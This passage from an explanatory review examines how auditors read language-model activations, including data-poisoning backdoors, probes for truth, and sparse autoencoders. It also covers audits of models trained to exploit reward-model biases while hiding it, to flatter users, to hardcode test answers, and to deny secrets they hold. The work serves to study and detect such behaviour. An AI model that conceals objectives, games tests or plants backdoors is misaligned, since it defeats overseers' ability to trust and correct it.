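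Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models also handle one concept through several disconnected mechanisms. They report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. So few trials on an old model are weak evidence, and the wider claim rests mostly on analogy with networks that generate images. The possibility still matters for an audit, because a cluster that a model uses to count pencils might play no part when it counts chickens.

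Internal differences of this kind can affect behaviour after further training. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeatedly retrained networks on part of their inputs, first towards a variation of the original pattern and then back, and measured their performance on the inputs left out of retraining. Networks that represented a regularity once and reused it forgot substantially less than networks that started with equivalent outputs but were more disorganised internally. The advantage depended on the new examples not departing too far from the existing structure. An auditor who approves a model because its outputs are right may therefore know little about how it will behave after its next update.

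### When a push has the predicted effect

The best evidence that concepts can be read from activations comes from experiments in which researchers change the activations and the network behaves as they predicted. Lampinen and colleagues estimated the difference between the average activations with and without each property in the networks trained on lists of zeros and ones. They then added or subtracted multiples of this difference while the network processed new lists.

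Pushing along the easy property's direction could reverse the network's answer about that property for every list, without changing any answer about the hard property. Pushing along the hard property's direction likewise changed only the answers about the hard property, unless the push was extremely large. Reversing those answers took a smaller push than for the easy property, as one would expect if the hard property's two groups lie closer together.

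This result meets a standard that Lampinen and colleagues adopt in later work, following a pragmatic view common in neuroscience. The standard is that an investigator can reliably read the information from the activity, and that changing the activity alters behaviour in the expected way. When both conditions hold, it is hard to argue that the structure is just a by-product. The underdetermination problem is also much smaller here, because the researchers made the properties statistically independent and knew which one each output should indicate.

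Results from language models are less tidy. Sakata and colleagues' interventions on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded about two-thirds of the time for places and less often for other hierarchies. Even that success rate is much stronger evidence than a cluster, because the researchers had specified which answer the model should prefer. It is harder to change one concept without affecting others, and the interventions in Kozlowski and Boutyline's experiment had side effects on similar scales.

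### What the intervention on numerals shows

Cacioli's intervention, performed only on the ordinary Llama model, is harder to interpret. Cacioli trained a probe to separate numbers below 10 from the rest, then pushed the activations along the probe's direction while the model compared two numbers to pick the larger. Cacioli measured how much this changed the model's confidence, meaning the gap between the two answers' scores before the model converts them into probabilities.

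| Layer | Change in confidence from the category direction | Average change from random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The effect fell by a factor of 34 between layers 5 and 16. (Cacioli's text gives a factor of about 60, which doesn't match the figures.) But the boundary was clearer at layer 16 than at layer 5. Cacioli concludes that the layer with the clearest structure isn't the one with the largest effect.

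The result at layer 5 shows that later layers respond to something along the category direction, but not that they respond to the number of digits. For numbers from 4 to 20, having two digits has a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of the number, and the task was to compare sizes. The push could therefore have worked by changing how later layers represent a number's size.

The comparison with random directions doesn't rule out that confidence depends on size alone. In this model's 4,096-unit layers, a random direction has a typical cosine of only about 0.012 with any given direction. If the category direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the size direction, and the effect is proportional to the cosine, then size alone would give the category direction about 64 times the effect of a random one. Cacioli found a ratio of 70 at layer 5. A better control would be a direction that separates numbers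 below 15 from the rest, because it would also vary with size but not with the number of digits.

The effect is also hard to interpret because the push raised confidence at layer 5 but lowered it at layer 8. Cacioli suggests that the direction plays different roles at different depths. That may be true, but the intervention was exploratory and the main hypotheses didn't predict this pattern. The change of 0.62 was also modest and would seldom reverse an answer, since Llama's confidence normally averaged about 8.

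The tiny effect at layer 16 doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the structure there, because the pushes may not have been comparable across layers. Cacioli scaled each push by the length of the probe's weight vector. A probe trained to predict 0 for one group and 1 for the other needs smaller weights when the groups are further apart. If their centres are 2 apart, weights of length 0.5 are enough, and the push covers a quarter of the gap. At a distance of 20, the weights need a length of just 0.05, so the push covers a four-hundredth of the gap. These proportions are approximate because Cacioli's probe also penalised large weights, but the layers with the clearest structure could still have received the weakest pushes relative to the distances within them.

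The results for random directions suggest the same thing, since their effect also fell, to about a fifth of its layer 5 size by layer 16. That leaves a further drop, by a factor of about 6.5, that was specific to the category direction. Cacioli's conclusion could still be right, but supporting it would take an experiment in which every push covers the same share of the gap.

### How interventions mislead

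A successful intervention can make an investigator think they have found the whole mechanism when they have found only part of it. Suppose a network outputs yes whenever the sum of two signals is positive, and each signal is normally either −1 or 1. Adding 10 to the first signal always produces a yes, whatever the second one is. The network ordinarily uses both signals equally, but an investigator who tried only this change might conclude that the first one controls the output. Lampinen and colleagues call this causal preemption. Smaller changes, within the range that real inputs produce, reduce the risk.

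Choosing which directions to push introduces another bias. Investigators usually find candidate directions with principal components, regression or clustering, and these methods favour properties that take up a lot of variance. Investigators can then confirm by intervention that every property they found matters, and still miss other important ones. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking which parts of it the known directions don't explain.

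Adding a direction and removing it also test different things. If an auditor adds the direction for "this is a test" and the model becomes more cautious, she has shown that later layers can respond to it. She can test whether the model relies on it by removing the variation along that direction from the model's activations on real test prompts and checking whether the caution disappears. If the caution remains, the model may also be able to produce it another way, perhaps through another layer or another property of the prompts, so a null result is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

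### From a visible cluster to a predicted effect

The kinds of evidence for a concept can be put in order, from weakest to strongest, by the alternative explanations they exclude.

1. **A cluster is visible on a plot.** The plotting method may have created or exaggerated it.
2. **The separation is present in the original activations.** It is larger than at false boundaries, in untrained networks or with shuffled labels. The structure is then real, but it may follow a correlated property. The comparisons at 15 and 150 give Cacioli's digit boundary this kind of support.
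3. **A probe recovers the category from new inputs and does much worse on a control task.** The information is available to later layers, which may or may not use it.
4. **The structure follows the category when correlated properties vary separately.** For numerals, this means inputs such as "07" and "ten". For safety tests, it means ordinary prompts with the length, tone and subject of a test.
5. **Changing the activations changes the output.** The effect should exceed that of equally large pushes along directions for rival properties. Cacioli's intervention has random controls but no control for size, so it only partly reaches this level.
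6. **The output changes as the investigator predicted, and unrelated answers stay the same.** The push should be no larger than the differences between real inputs, and removing the direction should weaken the behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues' small networks passed the tests of prediction and specificity.
7. **The prediction holds for inputs and tasks that played no part in finding the direction.** A direction for two-digit numbers, found in sentences about quantities, should change the answer when someone asks how many characters a page number takes up. For a direction that seems to represent being tested, the auditor would write down the expected change in behaviour first, then try the push on prompts from a source she had never used.

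## Can an auditor find a category nobody has named?

An auditor can sometimes find a category nobody has named, but she has to supply part of the answer herself. To train a probe, she needs a category and labelled examples of it. If a model separates inputs in a way nobody thought to label, she must first find the groups and then work out what their members have in common. Researchers have tried splitting activations into clusters, searching for a direction with the logical properties of truth, and learning a dictionary of thousands of directions.

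### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can add examples to a training set can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave whenever the input contains a certain trigger. For example, the attacker might add pictures of stop signs with a sticker, labelled as speed limits. The trained network then recognises ordinary stop signs but mistakes any stop sign with the sticker for a speed limit. Tests on ordinary pictures don't reveal the backdoor, and only the attacker knows the trigger.

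Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that the network gives genuine and poisoned examples the same label for different reasons. It recognises a speed limit by its usual features, and a poisoned picture by the features of a stop sign together with a sticker. This difference should be visible in the activations. Their method has five steps:

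1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run the training examples through it and record the activations in the last hidden layer.
3. Take all the examples with one label and reduce their activations to ten numbers each. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently.
4. Divide the examples into two groups with k-means.
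5. Decide whether one of the groups is poisoned, then repeat steps 3 to 5 for the next label.

The fourth step worked almost perfectly in their experiments. When 10 per cent of each class of handwritten digits was poisoned, the two groups matched the genuine and poisoned images with 99.97 per cent accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels in the same way gave 58.6 per cent. The fourth step was 100 per cent accurate for traffic signs and film reviews.

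The fifth step is harder, because k-means produces two groups whether or not there is poison. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of judging the groups. The first compared their sizes, on the assumption that an attacker can poison only a minority of a class. The second used the silhouette score. For the third, they trained a new network without the suspect group and had it classify that group. They divided the number of examples that received their original label by the number that received the most common other label. A ratio below 1 suggests poison. They applied all three checks to clean and poisoned versions of ten classes.

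| Check | Clean classes | Poisoned classes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examples in the smaller group | 30–47% | 9–29% |
| Silhouette score | 0.07–0.11 | 0.09–0.33 |
| Ratio after retraining | 3.5–316 | 0–0.13 |

Only the ratio separates the two columns clearly, and computing it requires training another network. Chen and colleagues suggest a silhouette threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. But a threshold of 0.15 would miss three of the ten poisoned classes, and a threshold of 0.10 would flag three clean classes.

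The silhouette scores are low partly because of noise, as in the earlier example of a wide layer. Independent component analysis usually gives all ten components the same variance. If the poisoned examples differ from the genuine ones along only one component and the other nine are noise, even a perfect split has a silhouette of about 0.17 when 15 per cent of the class is poisoned, and about 0.11 when 30 per cent is. The poisoned class with the lowest score was warning signs, 30 per cent of which were poisoned.

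A class can also contain natural groups, and k-means might find those instead of the poison. To test this, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. The method still separated the poison with 99.9 per cent accuracy. They suggest this worked because the network had to learn to distinguish the poison's original classes from the merged class, but not 7s from 8s. This explanation may not hold for every network, since Yang and colleagues found that unlabelled sub-classes can remain separate within a class.

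Once the groups exist, a person can often name them quickly. Among the film reviews labelled negative, the smaller group had 479 reviews. Its most characteristic words included "good", "fun" and the start of "travelerthehorse", an odd signature that was the trigger.

Later results are much worse. Poisoned examples may not form a separate cluster. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested activation clustering on three models of program code, with 5 to 20 per cent of the training data poisoned and no explicit trigger. The method either missed many poisoned examples or discarded much of the clean data, and it raised false alarms on unpoisoned data. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), activation clustering removed 4 per cent of the poisoned recordings and 24 per cent of the clean ones from a speech-command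 classifier's training data. Deleting 24 per cent of the recordings at random would have removed about 24 per cent of the poisoned ones.

Researchers still use the method as a baseline. *SAGE* (2026) proposes a newer defence, compares it with this method, and states that the method assumes poisoned examples form a distinct cluster within their label. The problem extends beyond clustering. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes that most training-time defences remain largely ineffective when poisoned examples look statistically normal.

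### A direction for truth

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a distinction that people can't always label, between statements a model represents as true and statements it represents as false. A language model may repeat a common misconception even if its activations contain information about the right answer. On hard questions, people may not know the right answer, so they can't label examples to train a probe.

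Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts with yes-no questions. Each question is turned into two statements by adding an answer, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers record the model's activations for both. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, so they subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No". They then train a linear probe to give the two statements probabilities of being true, p₊ and p₋, by minimising the average over all questions of

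loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second discourages the probe from giving both statements a probability of one half. If the probe assigns 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it assigns 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25. The formula doesn't include the right answers, so the loss can't show which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues therefore scored the probe both ways and kept the better result.

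Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers. A probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7 per cent. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. With these prompts, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The probe's accuracy on that model did not fall (82.1 per cent before and 83.8 after), so the probe was detecting something other than the answer the model was about to give.

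*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) argues that this something is whichever distinction is most prominent in the activations. The paper first proves that the loss doesn't single out truth. A probe can instead track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. For questions that do, the probe gives the "Yes" statement a probability of 1 and the "No" statement 0, and for all other questions it does the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and are never hedged, so the loss is zero, even though the probe answers yes to every question that mentions an animal and no to all others.

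The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe could express them all or that training would produce one of them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see which distinction a trained probe learns.

One of these used film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In the ordinary version, each review appeared in a pair of prompts, one ending with the claim that its sentiment was positive and the other with the claim that it was negative. The altered version introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies. After the review, the prompt gave Alice's opinion of it, positive or negative, and then ended with the speaker's own verdict, which differed within each pair as before. The researchers assigned Alice's opinion at random, so it carried no information about the review.

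They recorded activations at layer 30 of 80 and trained the probe from 50 random starting points. They also tried two simpler methods that use no labels, k-means with two groups and the first principal component of the differences between paired activations. For comparison, they included probes with random weights and a probe trained on the correct sentiments.

Without Alice, all the unsupervised methods classified the reviews well. With Alice in the prompt, they predicted her opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. The activations still encoded the sentiment. On a plot of the first three principal components, the statements formed groups by Alice's opinion, and each group had subgroups by the review's sentiment. Without labels, the search had no criterion for choosing the subgroups over the groups.

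Even the label "Alice's opinion" may be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the direction could instead track whether the speaker's verdict uses the same word as Alice's ("positive" or "negative"). Both descriptions fit every prompt in the experiment equally well.

The prompt may be too contrived to resemble a real audit, and the effect weakened when the researchers made the distractor subtler. In one version, Alice never stated an opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples showed that she gave wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then followed Alice on texts about companies, while the simpler methods mostly still gave the right topic. The probes that followed Alice differed from the other contrast-consistent probes only in their random starting weights, so an auditor who trained just one could not know which kind she had.

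An earlier analysis that Farquhar and colleagues cite found that the principal component, which ignores the logic of negation, was about 97 to 98 per cent as effective as contrast-consistent search. The success of contrast-consistent search therefore came mostly from pairing the statements. Pairing removes nearly everything about the review or the question, since both statements contain it, and leaves the few things that depend on the answer. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, between "Yes" and "No", and that the method then relies on the second most prominent difference being knowledge.

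Burns defended the approach by suggesting that only a few directions in a model can behave like truth, so an investigator could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs is about as consistent as the truth. Even with only ten candidates, the natural way to choose among them is to test them on questions with known answers, so the approach would still need labels.

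*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) starts with multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to mislead. For each question, the method subtracts the average activation for the wrong options from the activation for the right one, then averages these differences over all the questions. On a new question, it takes the option furthest along the resulting direction as the one the model recognises as correct. Averaging cancels a distracting feature that favours right and wrong options equally often, as Alice's random opinions would, but not one that usually agrees with the truth, such as what most people believe.

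### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

Both of these methods look for one distinction at a time. A sparse autoencoder can produce thousands of candidate distinctions at once, one for each direction in its dictionary. It assumes that a layer represents more properties than it has units, by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This is possible only if few of the properties apply to any one input.

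For an activation vector *x*, the autoencoder first calculates how strongly each feature is active, and then rebuilds the vector from the features:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The function σ turns negative values into zero, so most features can be completely inactive. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average of

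‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_j(x)

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activation. The second adds up the activities of all the features, and λ sets how much that sum counts. Without the second term, the autoencoder could use a little of every feature for every input. The directions must also have a fixed length, or the network could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activities smaller. Some newer versions replace the penalty with a rule, such as keeping only the *k* most active features and setting the rest to zero.

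These dictionaries are large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on 500 million tokens of web text. For a layer of Gemma 2 2B with 2,304 units, each dictionary had 73,728 features, with 80 to 320 active at a time.

Training produces numbered directions without names. To label one, an investigator collects the passages in which it is most active, and usually a language model looks for what they share and writes a short description. The investigator then tests the description. For example, the investigator marks words in several passages and asks a language model, which has only the description to go on, in which passages the marked words are the ones that activated the direction. If the model is usually right, the direction gets a high interpretability score.

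### One concept in several pieces

The penalty on activity makes dictionaries practical to read, but it also favors some arrangements of features that don't match the concepts people would expect. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of India and Asia. In this example, a text about any Asian country adds (1, 0) to the activation, and a text about India adds a further (0, 1), giving (1, 1). A dictionary with one feature for each of these directions rebuilds the India text by activating both at strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If the India feature instead points along (1, 1), at the same fixed length, it can rebuild the text alone at strength 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ.

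Reconstruction is perfect with both dictionaries, so the loss favours the second. But the second dictionary's "Asia" feature does not activate on text about India, which researchers call absorption. Someone labelling the feature from the passages that activate it most would see Japan, Thailand and Vietnam, write "Asia", and not notice that India is missing.

A related problem is splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In one early study, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, divided into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. *A is for Absorption* (2024) detects splitting by training a probe on a few features at a time. If a probe for words that begin with L does much better with two features than with one, the dictionary has probably split that category. The study found that wider and sparser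 dictionaries also had more absorption.

The frequency of absorption is less certain. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the mathematical result covers only one simple family of dictionaries and doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary would absorb anything. The measured rates depend on three thresholds that the researchers set by hand, and have no accompanying estimate of false positives.

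Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, used a more general method that catches missed instances whatever their cause. For each feature, they gathered 15 passages that activated it and had a language model write ten new passages of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. They didn't use written descriptions of the features, because a new passage could then fail to activate a feature just because the description was wrong.

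They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new passages doesn't explain these failures. Human judges who didn't know where a passage came from rated 79 per cent of the ones that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of real examples.

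Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries. It was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million, where a typical feature missed about one passage in seven. Tian and colleagues excluded from these averages any feature that was too rare to yield 15 examples in two million tokens, and any that often stopped responding when the passage was shortened. At a million features, this removed 79 per cent of them. Nobody knows how sensitive the excluded features are, and an auditor looking for a rare behaviour would be particularly interested in the rare ones.

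### Dictionaries of different sizes

If every model had one correct list of features, a large enough dictionary might find it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested whether dictionaries are complete and whether their features can be broken down further.

To test whether a dictionary was complete, the researchers added features from a larger GPT-2 dictionary to a smaller one. A feature that improved the reconstruction captured something the smaller dictionary had missed. Adding a duplicate usually made the reconstruction worse, because the autoencoder then represented the same thing twice. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and nothing in a dictionary of 768 resembled it. By the researchers' measure, 657 of the 1,536 features had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary.

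Leask and colleagues tested whether the features were basic units by training a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. The second autoencoder had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. For example, the feature for Albert Einstein decomposed into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check whether such decompositions made sense, they gave a language model the descriptions of the parts and asked which of five features they belonged to. The model was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

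The decomposition accounts for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, but the penalty gives a good reason to expect such composites. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six features and use two of them for a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, would use only one, so it has a lower penalty even though it contains no feature for "blue".

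If a dictionary has no feature for a category, an auditor therefore can't conclude that the model lacks that category. She also can't treat the number of features about a topic as a fact about the model, since a dictionary of a different size would give a different number. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, rather than abandoning the method.

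### Readable features in random networks

A clear description of a feature doesn't show that the model learned it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that automated scores did not separate trained transformers from random ones. The researchers took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, trained autoencoders on the resulting activations and scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

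The scores were closest in the larger models. In the smaller ones, the trained networks scored higher, which agrees with an earlier finding for one-layer networks. The scoring did measure something, because the scores fell almost to chance in a control where a word got a new random vector every time it occurred.

The scores did not capture one difference between features from random and trained networks. In random networks, a feature tended to respond to one token or a handful of them, at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. A feature that responds only to the word "bank" is easy to describe and will score well, but a random network keeps different words apart without having learned anything about them. An auditor can therefore discount features tied to single words and pay more attention to those that respond to many phrasings of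 one idea.

Korznikov and colleagues tested for the same weakness by randomising the autoencoder instead of the model. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, compared with 0.72. The similar scores are less damning than they sound, because the partly random dictionaries could still have learned a good deal. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, which is enough to bring one that started at right angles to some property to a cosine of 0.6 with it.

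Their other experiment is more worrying for auditors because they knew the right answer. They built artificial activations from 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were active in about 6 per cent of examples and others in only three per million. Four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features per input, recovered 43 per cent. All four mainly found the most common directions. When every direction was equally common, the fourth recovered practically all of them, so the failure isn't inevitable, but real text is much more like the uneven case.

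Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that critics have tested them on the wrong tasks. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* argues that the negative results come from tasks in which the investigator already knows the concept, such as detecting or removing it, rather than tasks in which she is trying to discover one. Although a simple probe may well be better at detecting a known concept, investigators can't use it to discover a new one.

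This answers some of the criticisms better than others. A feature that misses half the instances of its concept makes a poor detector, but it can still give an auditor the idea, and she can then collect examples and train a probe. Splitting matters less too, because she needs to notice only one of the pieces. But a rare category that never gets a feature gives her nothing to notice. And if a random network would have produced the same feature, the idea came from the text and not from what the model learned. The random-network study doesn't reject the method either. It calls the usual scores useful but insufficient, and recommends routinely comparing dictionaries with random baselines.

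### What the auditor has to add

An auditor may suspect that a model treats some prompts differently without knowing which ones. To use clustering, she must guess how many groups there are, which set of prompts to divide, and whether the interesting group is the smaller one. Chen and colleagues could guess well because an attacker who plants a backdoor has to mislabel a minority of one class. The distinctions a language model makes on its own need not follow this pattern.

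To run a search like that of Burns and colleagues, an auditor must supply pairs of inputs that differ in the respect she cares about and in as little else as possible. She could write each request twice, once as a test and once as a real task, but then she has already named the category. The pairs also affect what else the search might find. If all the tests mention a fictional company, for example, it might find a direction for fictional companies.

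An auditor with a sparse autoencoder can start without a guess or a contrast, but she must judge which features matter. At one minute each, reading the labels and examples of 73,728 features would take about 30 working weeks, and a million features would take eight years. Language models can do much of the reading. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system that finds groups of related features by following the links between neighbours in a dictionary. It recovered groups of languages more reliably than standard clustering, but the user still has to start by naming a target, such as a particular language. The auditor could instead shorten the list by keeping only the features that are more active on prompts where the model behaved oddly. But this is a contrast, and it will leave out any feature that was equally active when the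 model behaved normally.

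## What have audits based on activations found?

Tools that read activations have helped auditors uncover behaviours that researchers planted in language models. In two comparisons from 2025 and 2026, however, auditors usually learned more by choosing better prompts. Such comparisons are possible because the researchers know which behaviours they planted. Developers now also read activations when they examine their own models before release, but that evidence is harder to judge because nobody knows the right answer.

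### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues have since released a version that other researchers can study, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

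Marks and colleagues' model had the general aim of exploiting biases in reward models, which developers use to train chat models. A reward model is a separate network that stands in for human raters. It scores the chat model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model scores recipes slightly too high when they contain chocolate, the chat model can raise its score by putting chocolate in an omelette.

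The model audited in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) was trained in two stages. The text for the first stage included synthetic documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. They ranged from a preference for chocolate in recipes to an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. An auditor who noticed that the model favored chocolate in recipes still had to work out why.

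Three of the four teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). Four results can't show which tools mattered, because teams differ in skill and can't play again once they know the answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore had automated agents play the same game. These agents were language models that could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, an agent used these tools to hypothesize that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by asking questions.

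According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved the game 13 per cent of the time. It tended to fix on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. These figures may overstate how well the agents perform, since Anthropic also used the game to develop them.

Anthropic credited the successes to interpretability tools and to a search of the training data by meaning, but the two overlapped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model, but failed when the autoencoder's training text left out the invented documents. The successful autoencoder may therefore have been a complicated way of searching for the incriminating text. An outside auditor without the training data couldn't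 have built it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test with a sparse autoencoder trained only on generic text. The autoencoder had features for particular biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but the agents cited none for the idea of reward-model bias in their reports. It didn't reliably help the agents in any of the set-ups. These results fit the earlier experiments with artificial activations, in which autoencoders mainly recovered the most common directions, since reward-model bias, the concept that explained the model's behaviour, was much rarer in ordinary text than chocolate.

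Agents that could search only the first-stage training data did better than agents that could search all of it. The agents seemed to assume that misbehaviour comes from the later stages of training, so they looked mainly at the later data when they had it. With only the first-stage data, they searched for terms such as "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

### Fifty-six models, fourteen behaviours

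One hidden objective is a narrow basis for judging auditing tools. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. One copy flattered every user, another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gave only praise to Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally.

The researchers trained 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. They planted a behaviour by training on either conversations that displayed it or documents that described it. The milder training against confession used only examples of good concealment, while the stronger one also used confessions as examples of what to avoid.

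An automated agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
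| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. Prefilling sets the first words of the target's answer. None of these techniques requires access to activations, but many public chat services don't offer them. They scored higher because the helper model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques scored between 34.5 and 35.0 per cent, no better than ordinary conversation.

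Five of the tools used activations: a sparse autoencoder, two kinds of steering, the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to earlier activations to see which words they make likely, and activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations. On models with the milder concealment, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent after training on documents, but success stayed at about 34 per cent after training on conversations. On models with the stronger concealment, they lowered success by an average of 3.5 percentage points after training on documents and 3.8 points after training on conversations.

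No tool, including the prompting tools, added more than 2.1 points on the hardest group of models, which were trained on conversations with the stronger concealment. Training can also weaken the link between a model's activations and its behaviour, so a tool that works on one model may fail on a later version.

Activation tools helped the agent find some behaviours but not others. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. In the version trained on documents with the milder concealment, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it noticed features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those subjects, and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 using prefilling with a helper. No activation tool helped with the model that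 praised Anthropic's researchers. User sampling revealed the praise in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

The auditing agent sometimes had good evidence but still guessed badly. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Steering towards honesty made the audits worse, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent investigated them. A more capable agent might use the same tools better, so these results depend on the agent as well as the tools.

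Tian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between a feature's interpretability score and its sensitivity to text like its own examples, so choosing features that are easy to interpret wouldn't ensure that they respond reliably to such text.

Auditors also need to know how often the agent makes false accusations, which AuditBench's success rates don't measure. A run could count as successful even if nine of the agent's ten guesses were wrong. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

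### Secrets the model needn't think about

Questioning also did better in a second benchmark, where auditors looked for specific facts instead of behaviours. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word such as "gold". Another followed instructions hidden in base64 code. The third gave advice suited to a user of one gender but, when asked, answered that it didn't know the user's gender.

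A small language model acted as auditor and guessed the secret from one exchange. Cywiński and colleagues tested whether extra information from the target's activations improved its guesses. To find informative features in a sparse autoencoder, they used the score

average activation on the chosen words × log(1 / how often the feature is active in general)

The logarithm lowers the scores of features that are active almost everywhere. For example, a feature with an average activation of 2 that responds to one word in ten gets half the score of a feature with an average activation of 1 that responds to one word in ten thousand.

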